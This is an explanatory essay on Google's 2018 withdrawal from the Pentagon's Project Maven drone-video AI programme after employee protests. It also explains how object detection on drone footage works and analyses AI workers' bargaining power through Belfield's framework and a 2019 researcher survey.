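# The Project Maven protests and employee refusal as a means of restraining AI

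## Project Maven and the idea of employee refusal

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme, begun in April 2017, that applies artificial intelligence to military intelligence, initially to drone video. Google worked on it as a contractor. In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested, the company announced that it would let the contract lapse. The episode is the best-known case of employee refusal in AI, in which workers, alone or together, decline or threaten to decline to build or support something their employer wants built. It raises the question of whether the people who build AI systems can restrain the companies that employ them. Restraint here means a decision not to build, sell or deploy a system, or to do so later or under limits.

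### Too much video

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, or Project Maven. *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017) gave the team a narrow first task, which was to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video for the campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Work wanted software that could detect and classify objects and raise alerts, and he wanted the team to fit it into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, ran it day to day. They started with six people, none of them an AI expert, and a budget of about $70 million, according to Allen (2017), a defence analyst who wrote an early and admiring account.

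The Pentagon's drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch, and nobody ever looked at most of it. Allen wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of that. The footage was sometimes very valuable. After a roadside bomb went off, analysts could rewind the feed to see who had planted it and where they had come from. But most of the time they did duller work, counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. Hiring had not fixed the problem, and Shanahan told a 2017 conference that adding another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, as Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported. Cukor hoped software would let one analyst do the work of two or three.

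The Pentagon started with video because outside experts had advised it to pick a problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Allen thought that counting things in drone footage fitted this description. Google's staff later argued largely about whether it did.

### From a frame of footage to a box on a screen

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "truck". A detector also says where in the picture the truck is. Maven needed both, and both start with human labour. In the usual method, people go through thousands of images, mark each object and give it a name from a fixed list. Maven's list had 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000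 images, and the team hoped for a million by the end of January. (Service members who had volunteered for this sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery, as the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, told The Wire China.)

Engineers then run the labelled images through a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. For each image, the network produces a score for every class. The training procedure compares those scores with the human label and adjusts the network's numbers so that the correct class scores a little higher next time. After enough repetitions, the scores are often right for images similar to the training images, even though no engineer has written a rule for what a truck looks like.

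Once the network is running on live footage, the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. The software splits the video into still frames. Each frame is a grid of numbers, which record the colour or brightness of each pixel.
2. The network combines neighbouring pixels into edges, edges into shapes, and shapes into patterns that went with particular labels during training.
3. It marks out regions that may hold an object and scores each region against every class: 0.83 for "vehicle", say, and 0.09 for "building".
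4. The software throws away regions whose best score falls below a threshold, and draws a labelled box around each of the others.
5. A human analyst looks at the box and decides whether it matters.

A low detection threshold produces many false boxes on the screen, while a high one causes the software to miss objects. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms judged every frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off as an object passed the threshold in one frame and fell below it in the next. Analysts in Somalia found this so distracting that they stopped using the software. They later returned to it, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had spotted. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*,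 a review of Manson's book. The labels such a system produces are statistical guesses, and they become less accurate as the scene differs more from the training images.

### Google's part in the process

Google was Cukor's first choice. According to Manson, he wanted DeepMind or Google Brain, the company's two well-known AI research groups, but got nowhere with either and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. The contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that this arrangement hid Google's role from the public.

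A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" to help recognise objects in unclassified data. Their report, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, broke the story in March 2018. TensorFlow is Google's free toolkit for machine learning, and an API is a set of rules that lets one program communicate with another (Bloomberg, *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*). By the spokesperson's account, Google supplied general-purpose tools for training and running a neural network, and the Pentagon did the remaining work.

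Other accounts describe a larger role for Google. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor wanted Google Cloud to supply the detection algorithms themselves and a digital map for displaying the results, "a kind of Google Earth for war". The employees who protested described a "customized AI surveillance engine" that would detect vehicles and track their movements. AI Business (2019), citing emails obtained by The Intercept, reported that work on labelling satellite imagery to train the algorithm began shortly after Google signed the contract. The larger role is easier to believe, because anyone could download TensorFlow for free, so the toolkit alone hardly explains why the Pentagon wanted a contract.

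### Does a label help to aim a weapon?

Some Google employees were outraged, Conger and Cameron's sources said, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, tried to reassure employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and "will not be used to launch weapons". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text of the April 2018 staff letter, in which the signers replied to Greene. They wrote that she had ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", but that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to assist in those tasks.

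Greene's position has more merit than the signers acknowledged. A human must act on the box on the screen before anything else happens, and Cukor had said in public that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The label "vehicle" doesn't show whose vehicle it is. Better detection might also spare bystanders, and people who worked on Maven argued this to Manson with some passion. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract was unconvinced, saying, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

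But people use labels to make decisions, and the same software can support different ones. Months before the protests, Allen wrote that the stakes are low when AI merely counts cars, but that analysts can also use drone surveillance to determine whether a person is directly taking part in hostilities and is therefore potentially open to attack. By the time the contract became public, The Intercept reported, the Pentagon had announced that intelligence analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against ISIS. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) describes the labels as a help to the troops who would pick the targets. Peter Asaro, a scholar who supported the protesters, summed up Maven's aim as improving the ability of drones to identify humans. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, wrote that automatic object detection could help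 set the stage for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack.

So the two sides could agree on every step in the list above and still disagree about how far down the chain a supplier's responsibility runs, which facts about the software can't settle. But the signers' guess about the Pentagon's intentions was more accurate than Greene's assurances suggested. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven founders she interviewed had always had targeting in mind, though for several years even internal discussions avoided the word.

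### Voice, exit and the power behind them

Two basic terms in the study of such disputes, voice and exit, come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who introduced them in 1970. Voice means trying to change an employer's decision from inside, by petition, letter or argument, as in the April 2018 letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Exit means leaving the employer, or credibly threatening to leave. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined Google in 2011, left in April 2018 and cited the lack of clear communication about the Maven contract and how the military was using Google's software. Hirschman meant the terms for customers as well as workers, but an employee who resigns gives up a salary, which is far more than a shopper loses by switching brands.

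That is why bargaining power matters, meaning the ability to harm the other side by not agreeing and to withstand the harm to oneself. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the early successes of AI workers to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. For example, a machine-learning researcher who quits over a contract in such a market has another offer within weeks, while the employer struggles to fill the vacancy.

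Replaceability is the degree to which other workers or companies will do the work that someone refuses. After Google withdrew from Maven, for example, an unnamed technology company took over its part of the project and planned to run some of the work on ordinary Google Cloud servers, according to an internal email obtained by The Intercept (2019). Employees can therefore have enough bargaining power to change what their own company does and still fail to stop the work they object to.

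### Refusing a task, a customer or a technology

Employees can refuse quite different things, one of which is a particular task. Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everybody else's on the network. It would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One source for Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) said that Urs Hölzle, a senior executive, told the engineers the company would postpone the feature; another said that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope. Bloomberg also noted that the feature was not technically very difficult, so Google could easily have found other engineers to build it.

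In June 2020 more than 1,600 Google employees asked Pichai to stop selling the company's technology to the police, as Fortune (2020) reported. They were refusing a customer, and other buyers could have gone on using the same products. In April 2026 hundreds of Google's AI researchers made a narrower request of this kind, urging Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified defence work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

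The Maven letter went further than either. Besides asking Google to cancel the project, the signers wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology" for any buyer, which would mean refusing to develop a technology at all. Academics and other researchers backed the demand in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC)'s *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The policy would still have bound only one company, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons everywhere. Castelino reported that in April 2018 the campaign counted 26 countries in favour of a ban, while five, including the United States and Russia, rejected negotiating any new international law on the subject.

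These differences determine who has to agree to a refusal and how easily someone can undo it. Employees can refuse a task without anyone's permission, but a manager can then give it to someone else. Turning away a customer requires a decision by executives, and because the product still exists, later executives can quickly reverse it. Giving up a technology would go furthest, but it is hard to define what that technology includes, because the software that finds a truck in drone footage is nearly the same as the software that finds one in holiday photographs.

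By this measure, the end of the Maven contract was less significant than its fame suggests. Google gave up one project but kept pursuing other Defense Department cloud contracts, as Bloomberg reported that same June. It had not refused the Pentagon as a customer, let alone refused to develop computer vision.

### Telling influence from resemblance

Later protests in the AI industry often resemble the one in 2018, but resemblance alone does not show that they grew out of it. Evidence for that would be that the later protesters cited the 2018 protest, that some of the same people took part in both, or that the later group copied the earlier one's methods.

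Citations, shared participants and copied methods all need a closer look before they count as evidence of Maven's influence. A citation has to come from the participants themselves. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) presents Maven as a notable case of employees pressing a company to change course, but this shows only that scholars remember it. Whether any protester acted on the memory remains open. People who took part in both campaigns are better evidence because they bring contacts and experience, although they may have joined each for unrelated reasons. A copied method counts only if it is distinctive, and a letter to the chief executive is not. Google's engineers were using both voice and exit well before Maven. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, several of them confronted Hölzle over allegations that the company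 had helped with the surveillance, and threatened to resign.

The resemblance between the 2018 and 2026 protests does not by itself show that the first influenced the second. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, opens by describing a major Pentagon AI contract, an open letter from hundreds of employees, resignations and a reversal by management before revealing that the year was 2018. This opening works because the events of 2026 began in much the same way. But the two protests involved the same employer, the same customer and a similar grievance, which would probably have produced a similar letter even if none of the 2026 signers had heard of Maven.

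## How the 2018 protest ended Google's Maven contract

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017. For the first five months, most employees had never heard of the deal, and objections from the few who knew had no effect. Google gave way about three months after the deal became public, telling its staff on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew the contract.

### What the contract was worth

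In August 2017 James Mattis, then defense secretary, spent half a day with Google's leaders, including Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin was eager to show him how much the company was learning about AI and cloud computing, according to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018). A month later Google won its place on Maven. Aileen Black, who led its government sales, called the bidding a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights".

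*Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) includes an email in which Black summarised the deal. She told colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She added: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to mean Google's own revenue, and other outlets repeated that reading. But the sentence literally refers to spending on the programme, and Google's share of the initial deal was only 50–60%. So $250 million a year is better treated as a ceiling on what Google hoped to earn from Maven than as a forecast.

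The money from Maven probably attracted Google less than what the contract could lead to. Black called the programme "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently a reference to the $10 billion, ten-year Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. The Pentagon was also "fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she described as "priceless". Kate Conger, who covered the story for the technology site Gizmodo, told PBS News Hour that Maven was meant to lead to further work.

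Google's executives knew the deal could embarrass them. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that it was "red meat to the media" and worried that reporters would write that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the news to "eventually get out" and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's own terms, but the company did not release it. The Intercept (2019) quoted another email from that month in which Black wrote of the need to "keep Google under the radar".

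### Objections through the proper channels

Some employees objected almost at once. In *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018), one of the campaign's leaders, interviewed under the pseudonym Kim, dated the first dissent to September 2017. By January at least a dozen teams knew about the project. A group from several parts of the company, including the cloud division, Google Brain and DeepMind, took its concerns to Diane Greene and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees, also found that several senior engineers had complained before most of the company knew about the project.

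These employees risked little beyond their managers' goodwill, and they changed nothing. Nine cloud engineers went further and refused to build the air gap, and sympathetic colleagues called them the "Group of Nine". Employees told Bloomberg that this refusal helped set off the larger protests.

The campaign also had an earlier model in the Never Again pledge of December 2016, in which more than 3,000 tech workers promised not to build a database that would identify people by race, religion or national origin. Many of them feared that Donald Trump would ask a technology company for a register of Muslims. Kim told Tarnoff that the Maven campaign was the pledge "in action", but much messier, because nobody would give engineers a project openly titled "Muslim database".

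In early 2018, the objectors gave up on official channels and described Maven in a post on Google's internal social network. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, was among those who drew attention to it, according to an account republished by the AI Now Institute. Fong-Jones opposed leaking product information to the press, arguing that leaks gave managers an excuse to tell staff less, but other employees evidently disagreed. The news spread on an internal mailing list around the end of February, and Gizmodo had it within days.

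### "Non-offensive uses only"

Conger and Cameron published their report on 6 March 2018, and Google confirmed the work to Fortune the same day (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). The Intercept followed with its own report later that month.

Over the next three months Google defended the work as harmless and minor. It said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses ...", and described the project as a pilot that used open-source tools on unclassified data. Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, and Kim recalled managers insisting that it was a one-off for which Google was building nothing custom.

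Whether the work was harmless was a matter of judgement, but there was evidence against the claim that it was minor. Black's emails contradict both the stated price and the claim that the work was a one-off. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept describes Google engineers continually working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. In October 2017 a team travelled to Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing it the following June.

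Greene partly conceded the point on 8 June, a week after the contract's fate was settled. She wrote to staff that she "did not always have accurate information" and that the contract "actually was a different number", but she didn't give the number. The original figure may have been an honest mistake, but she chose not to correct it earlier. She said she regretted that choice and had feared that a correction would leak and start another round of press coverage.

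### The letter to Pichai

The response to the internal post encouraged its writers to help draft an open letter to Pichai. The text, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full, makes two demands:

- **"Cancel this project immediately."** Google did not. It finished the contract and declined to seek another.
- **"Draft, publicise, and enforce a clear policy"** that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". Google met this in part, with AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work.

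The signers gave both moral and business reasons for these demands. They argued that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology, and that Microsoft's and Amazon's work with the military did not excuse Google's. They also predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", a concern executives could take seriously even if they did not share the signers' views on drone strikes.

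According to Kim, about a hundred people signed on the first night and a thousand over the following day. At the company's weekly all-hands meeting that same day, in March, Greene gave an unconvincing defence of the project. A woman stood up and said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work. She asked what voice she had beyond asking a question at a meeting. Brin replied that being allowed to ask was the voice she had, and that very few companies would permit it.

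Brin's remark was probably true, but employees reacted very badly to it. Kim said another five or six hundred people signed that day, and a thousand more the next.

A company spokesman said that most of the signatures dated from before Google had a chance to explain the situation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*, a summary of a New York Times report. If Kim's recollection is right, only about a thousand people signed before hearing Greene and Brin, and at least 1,500 signed afterward. Kim was hardly neutral and gave round numbers from memory. Still, Greene had also defended Maven on the internal network before the letter existed, so it's hard to argue that the signers had heard only one side.

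Someone leaked the letter to the New York Times in early April. The published counts differ mainly because people kept signing:

| Date | Employees who had signed |
|---|---|
| Early to mid-April 2018 | About 3,100 |
| Mid-May to June 2018 | More than 4,000 |
| Final total | Nearly 5,000 |

The April figure appears in 9to5Google and in the academics' May letter, which evidently used a count that was already out of date. Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) put the total above 4,000 by 16 May. Tarnoff and Kowitt both give nearly 5,000, which Kowitt identifies as the eventual total. Bloomberg pointed out that 4,000 was only about 5% of Google's full-time staff.

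Most employees risked little by signing the letter. Google had long encouraged employees to speak up, petitions on many subjects circulated there, and Kim mentioned nobody who suffered for signing this one. The low risk makes each signature weaker evidence of how far an employee would go, and it helps explain how the letter gathered thousands of names so quickly.

### More meetings, less trust

Management responded mainly by holding more meetings. A couple of weeks after the all-hands, it announced three two-hour sessions on Maven, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, open to anyone in the company. Staff first talked in small groups, where organisers encouraged "even the unpopular" opinions. Kim thought executives hoped someone in the room would defend the project for them, but nobody did. During the questions, a woman who had worked at Google for 13 years told the executives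 that for the first time she didn't trust them.

According to Kim, executives replied that "ethics is complicated." They promised principles to guide military work but would not pause the business while they wrote them. At a town hall on 11 April, Greene said the principles would be in place before Google committed to more military projects.

The next day Defense One reported that Google was quietly pursuing JEDI. Kim said the article "landed like a bombshell", because managers had told staff that Maven was not part of any wider collaboration with the Pentagon, but Pentagon officials were now describing it as a pilot for one.

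Employees organised into small groups that worked largely independently. One tracked resignations and another tracked press coverage. A third got colleagues to submit questions about Maven for every all-hands meeting and vote them up the list so that executives had to answer. Another made jokes about the project on Memegen, Google's internal meme generator. According to Kim, executives came to use the memes as a measure of discontent. An announcement list for everyone who had signed the letter kept the groups informed of each other's work.

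The campaign spread beyond California to offices including Dublin, Zurich and Montreal. Kowitt reported that managers sometimes argued that the contract supported "our" military, which meant little to employees who weren't American. Kim considered the international workforce "absolutely critical" because many supporters came from places where the American military had done great damage.

### A dozen resignations and a thousand academics

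On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) says their reasons ranged from the ethics of the work to the company's lack of openness about it. One had grown "less and less impressed" with how executives were treating people's concerns. Another, quoted by Common Dreams, "could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google" and so saw no reason to stay.

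Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, also quit over the project. She told Kowitt that her work would have enabled later stages of Maven, and she called the contract "such a betrayal". Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* mentions Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and concerns about diversity as additional reasons for other resignations.

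Almost every account from the time puts the number of resignations at about a dozen. The Intercept wrote "nearly a dozen" on 1 June, and Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported "at least a dozen" the next day. The exception is Tarnoff's introduction to the Kim interview, which says that "dozens resigned". Some people may have left quietly or later, and the organisers' list might have included them. But Kim gives no number in the interview itself, and without names or a published list, "about a dozen" is the safer figure. Those who resigned gave up far more than anyone did by signing the protest letter. Google publicly gave them the same answer it had given in March.

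Academics outside Google joined the protest the same week. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee, wrote a letter for the arms-control group ICRAC. They asked Google to end the contract, stay out of military technology and support a ban on autonomous weapons. They also asked for a promise that personal data would never be used in military operations, which the employees' letter had not requested. Early signatures came through personal contacts. Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google*, recalled signing at Irani's invitation.

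More than 90 academics had signed the open letter on the day of its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Intercept counted more than 700 signatories by 1 June, and ICRAC listed 1,179 by 25 June. The often-repeated figure of over 1,000 therefore includes hundreds of people who signed after Google had made its decision.

The academics gave up almost nothing by signing, but some of them were awkward for Google to ignore. Terry Winograd had supervised the doctoral work of Google co-founder Larry Page, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the best-known researchers in the field. Kim said the letter had a "massive effect" and put great pressure on Li, who was also a Stanford professor. Kim could see that the letter gave the campaign credibility, but was guessing about its effect on Li.

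### The announcement, and what it left out

At the cloud division's weekly "Weather Report" meeting on Friday 1 June, Greene said, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," and "there will be no follow-on to Maven," according to the version of her remarks that Bloomberg obtained. The organisers had not expected the announcement. Kim said some had started to lose heart after months with little sign of progress.

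Work on Maven would continue until March 2019. Kim wanted Google to cancel at once and admit a mistake, and Conger told PBS that she expected the protests to go on because employees had asked Google to cancel the contract and it hadn't. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. Beatrice Nolan wrote in 2026 that the revolt had made Google wary of any project to help the American defence industry, but Greene's division was still pushing for JEDI in the week Google decided to give up Maven. In 2019 Kent Walker, a senior executive, told staff that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care, according to an email obtained by The Intercept.

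### Why Google gave way

Three people at the meeting told Gizmodo that Greene had said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the passage, and Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) has the same remarks, seemingly from the same three people, so the two articles amount to one report. Her remarks are the most direct evidence of why Google didn't renew the contract, but "backlash" could mean angry staff, hostile headlines, reluctant recruits or a damaged brand.

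Fear for the brand can't by itself have made Google end the contract, because Li and Black discussed that danger in some detail in September 2017 and Google went ahead anyway. Something must later have caused the embarrassment they had foreseen.

Ending the contract took both employees and reporters, and it is hard to separate their effects. Reporters learned what was happening inside Google from people there, and the New York Times published the letter after it was leaked. Employees learned from Defense One what their managers hadn't told them. Kim thought that exposing management's false statements did as much damage as anything else in the campaign. The closest thing to a test came in the autumn of 2017, when employees objected without any press coverage and achieved nothing. But there were few objectors then, so it remains unclear whether thousands of signatures would have worked in private.

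Recruitment is the most speculative explanation. The signers predicted trouble with hiring, one employee who resigned could no longer recommend the company, and Kowitt reported that a few employees went on "interview strikes", refusing to help interview or recruit candidates. None of this shows that anyone turned down a job at Google because of Maven, or that executives had noticed a problem. There is better evidence that executives worried about the researchers Google already had. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion, and that many of its top AI researchers feared the contract was a first step towards advanced weapons.

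Pichai later played the protest down. In October, Business Insider India's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018) reported him as saying that it had little impact on management. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, and he repeated the line at a New York conference in November, according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO Pichai Says He's Still the Boss Amid Employee Revolts*. But according to Kowitt, he also said he had listened to the people building AI. Those people were employees too, and many of the most senior opposed the contract, so his account leaves room for employee influence. Pichai also had an obvious motive to play the protest down. On the day he spoke in New York, Google staff around the world were walking out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and he would hardly have wanted to tell them that protest works.

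The organisers had the opposite motive. Casilli wrote that Google published its principles "following our joint action", which gives the order of events but does not show that the action caused Google to publish them.

The decision was easier commercially because Google's $15 million share was trivial for a company of its size, and its chances of winning larger Pentagon contracts were already falling. BNN Bloomberg (2018) described Google as a long shot for the big Pentagon cloud contracts even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the systems that large agencies use. A senior defence official had also called the company's internal ambivalence "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. Google had taken on Maven partly to win bigger contracts, but the row over it was now hurting its chances. Executives probably did not use the protest as an excuse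 to abandon Pentagon work they had lost interest in, since they went on pursuing the JEDI cloud contract.

The documents that would show why Google decided not to renew the contract are not public. The leaked emails date from September 2017, about eight months before the decision, and they show executives' fears but don't explain why they changed their minds. The Intercept reported in 2019 that the Pentagon had found 5,000 pages about Google's work on Maven and withheld all of them on the grounds that they contained "critical infrastructure security information".

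The staff protest was still very probably necessary. In September 2017 Google's executives wanted the contract, expected it to grow and had already considered the bad publicity. By June 2018 they still wanted military business, and the main change was that thousands of their employees were objecting in public. It is much less certain that the protest would have been enough without newspaper coverage, or against a contract worth billions. Google could partly satisfy the protesters by letting the 18-month contract expire.

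## Where employees' bargaining power comes from

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did. He said researchers were scarce, so each of them had "a lot of power". Belfield quotes the remark at the start of his 2020 paper, which tries to explain that power by examining AI workers' campaigns from 2013 to 2019. The paper also makes forecasts, which can now be checked against almost seven years of events.

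### Experts whom people believe

Belfield first treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a term from political science for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works, agree on what counts as evidence and want the same policy. A standard example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such experts have influence because officials and executives believe them, regardless of who employs them. In April 2018, the month of the Maven letter, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected one of its centres of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The researchers could withhold only their collaboration and good opinion, but KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

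According to the research Belfield draws on, experts of this kind are more persuasive under five conditions:

- The issue is prominent and people are still uncertain about it.
- The experts can reach the people who decide, and understand them.
- There is respected data, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- They get involved early, or while officials still treat the question as a technical one.
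- They are more credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought AI researchers broadly met these conditions in 2020. He expected them to keep their access and status, but the subject to lose its novelty and become more political. He wrote that the window of influence "may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close".

That was a good forecast, although access has turned out to be less useful than he implied. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher there describes getting Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a court brief backing the AI company Anthropic against the Pentagon, but apparently failing to get him to stop Google's own military deal. The researcher also recalls Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreeing on stage to push his organisation for a public statement and promising a poll of its members. Neither the statement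 nor the poll appeared. This is one disappointed person's account, but it suggests that an eminent researcher's agreement with a campaign may lead to little.

### Five things that strengthen a threat to quit

Belfield then treats the same people as employees bargaining with an employer. He takes five factors from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis that determine how much each side can hurt the other, and makes a forecast for each.

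Employees' bargaining power depends partly on their company's product. A carmaker can build up stock before a strike, but an online service needs people to maintain it every day. Companies that sell to the public also have more to fear from bad publicity. Belfield compares Google, which needs millions of people to keep using its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on a few large clients. He expected little change in this factor, and there has been little, since the leading labs run public chatbots that need constant upkeep.

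**The structure of bargaining** is the set of rules and institutions around a dispute, such as unions and employment contracts. Belfield thought it was the one factor that clearly favoured employers, because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. He expected this to continue, though he thought money or legal help from outside groups could ease it somewhat. Unions have since become a little more visible. In February 2026 a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse Pentagon demands for unrestricted use of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). But employers can still fire critics. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October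 2026 for a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

**The technology of production.** AI companies depend on skilled people who are hard to replace, and they can't keep the work going with only a few of them. Belfield thought this source of power might weaken slightly if companies moved from research to more routine work. This looks like the least reliable of his forecasts, because he didn't consider that AI might start doing the work itself. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that companies now think AI "may even be able to replace engineers". Even if they are wrong, an employer who expects to need fewer engineers is less afraid of losing some.

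**The labour market.** Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists in the late 2010s ran from 22,400 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce they were. Belfield expected universities to train many more, but he could not say whether demand would grow faster. Layoffs have since weakened the position of ordinary tech staff, while companies still compete for the best-known researchers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes key employees leaving Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, to return to OpenAI. This split is awkward for protesters because the Maven campaign got most of its thousands of signatures from ordinary staff, but executives worried particularly about the top AI researchers involved.

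**Commitment to acting together.** Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. He wondered whether newcomers would feel the same, since they hadn't spent years at the same small conferences, and the question is still open. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened, but the Google researchers' letter against classified work, which Bloomberg reported, came a year later.

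### Did Google need its employees' agreement?

In an appendix, Belfield tries a third approach, borrowed from the study of parliaments. A "veto player" is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In theory, change is harder when there are more veto players, their positions are further apart and each group is more united.

Belfield applies this to autonomous weapons. Few leading American AI organisations were developing them, while the government and some managers wanted closer cooperation. He suggests that officials and managers thought they only needed each other's agreement, and were unprepared for employees to be a third party to the negotiation.

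Belfield's idea of an employee veto captures the surprise of 2018 but exaggerates what employees could do. Belfield defines a group's veto as something it exercises by majority, and the signers of the Maven letter were a small minority of Google's staff. Google also did not formally need their consent, and in 2026 it signed a Pentagon contract over its researchers' objections. Employees in 2018 could make a decision more damaging to the company, but they could not block it. They would have a real veto only if the people refusing were the only ones who could do the work.

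The idea does help explain why the end of a contract is a good moment to protest. While Maven was running, employees had to persuade Google to break an agreement. Once the contract was due to expire, the project would end unless executives chose to renew it, which would mean defending Maven to the staff again.

### What researchers said they would do

The best evidence of how far AI researchers might go in refusing work comes from a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision not to renew Maven, and 9% opposed it.

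The same people were much less united about military work in general. Each of them considered two of three kinds of work that other researchers in their country might do:

| Kind of military work | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | +0.5 |

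Maven was closer to surveillance than to an autonomous weapon, so some of the researchers who applauded Google's withdrawal probably had no strong objection to that kind of work. They may instead have distrusted the customer, the American military. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents who did their research in the United States rated their trust in the military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average, while the American public had rated it at 1.56.

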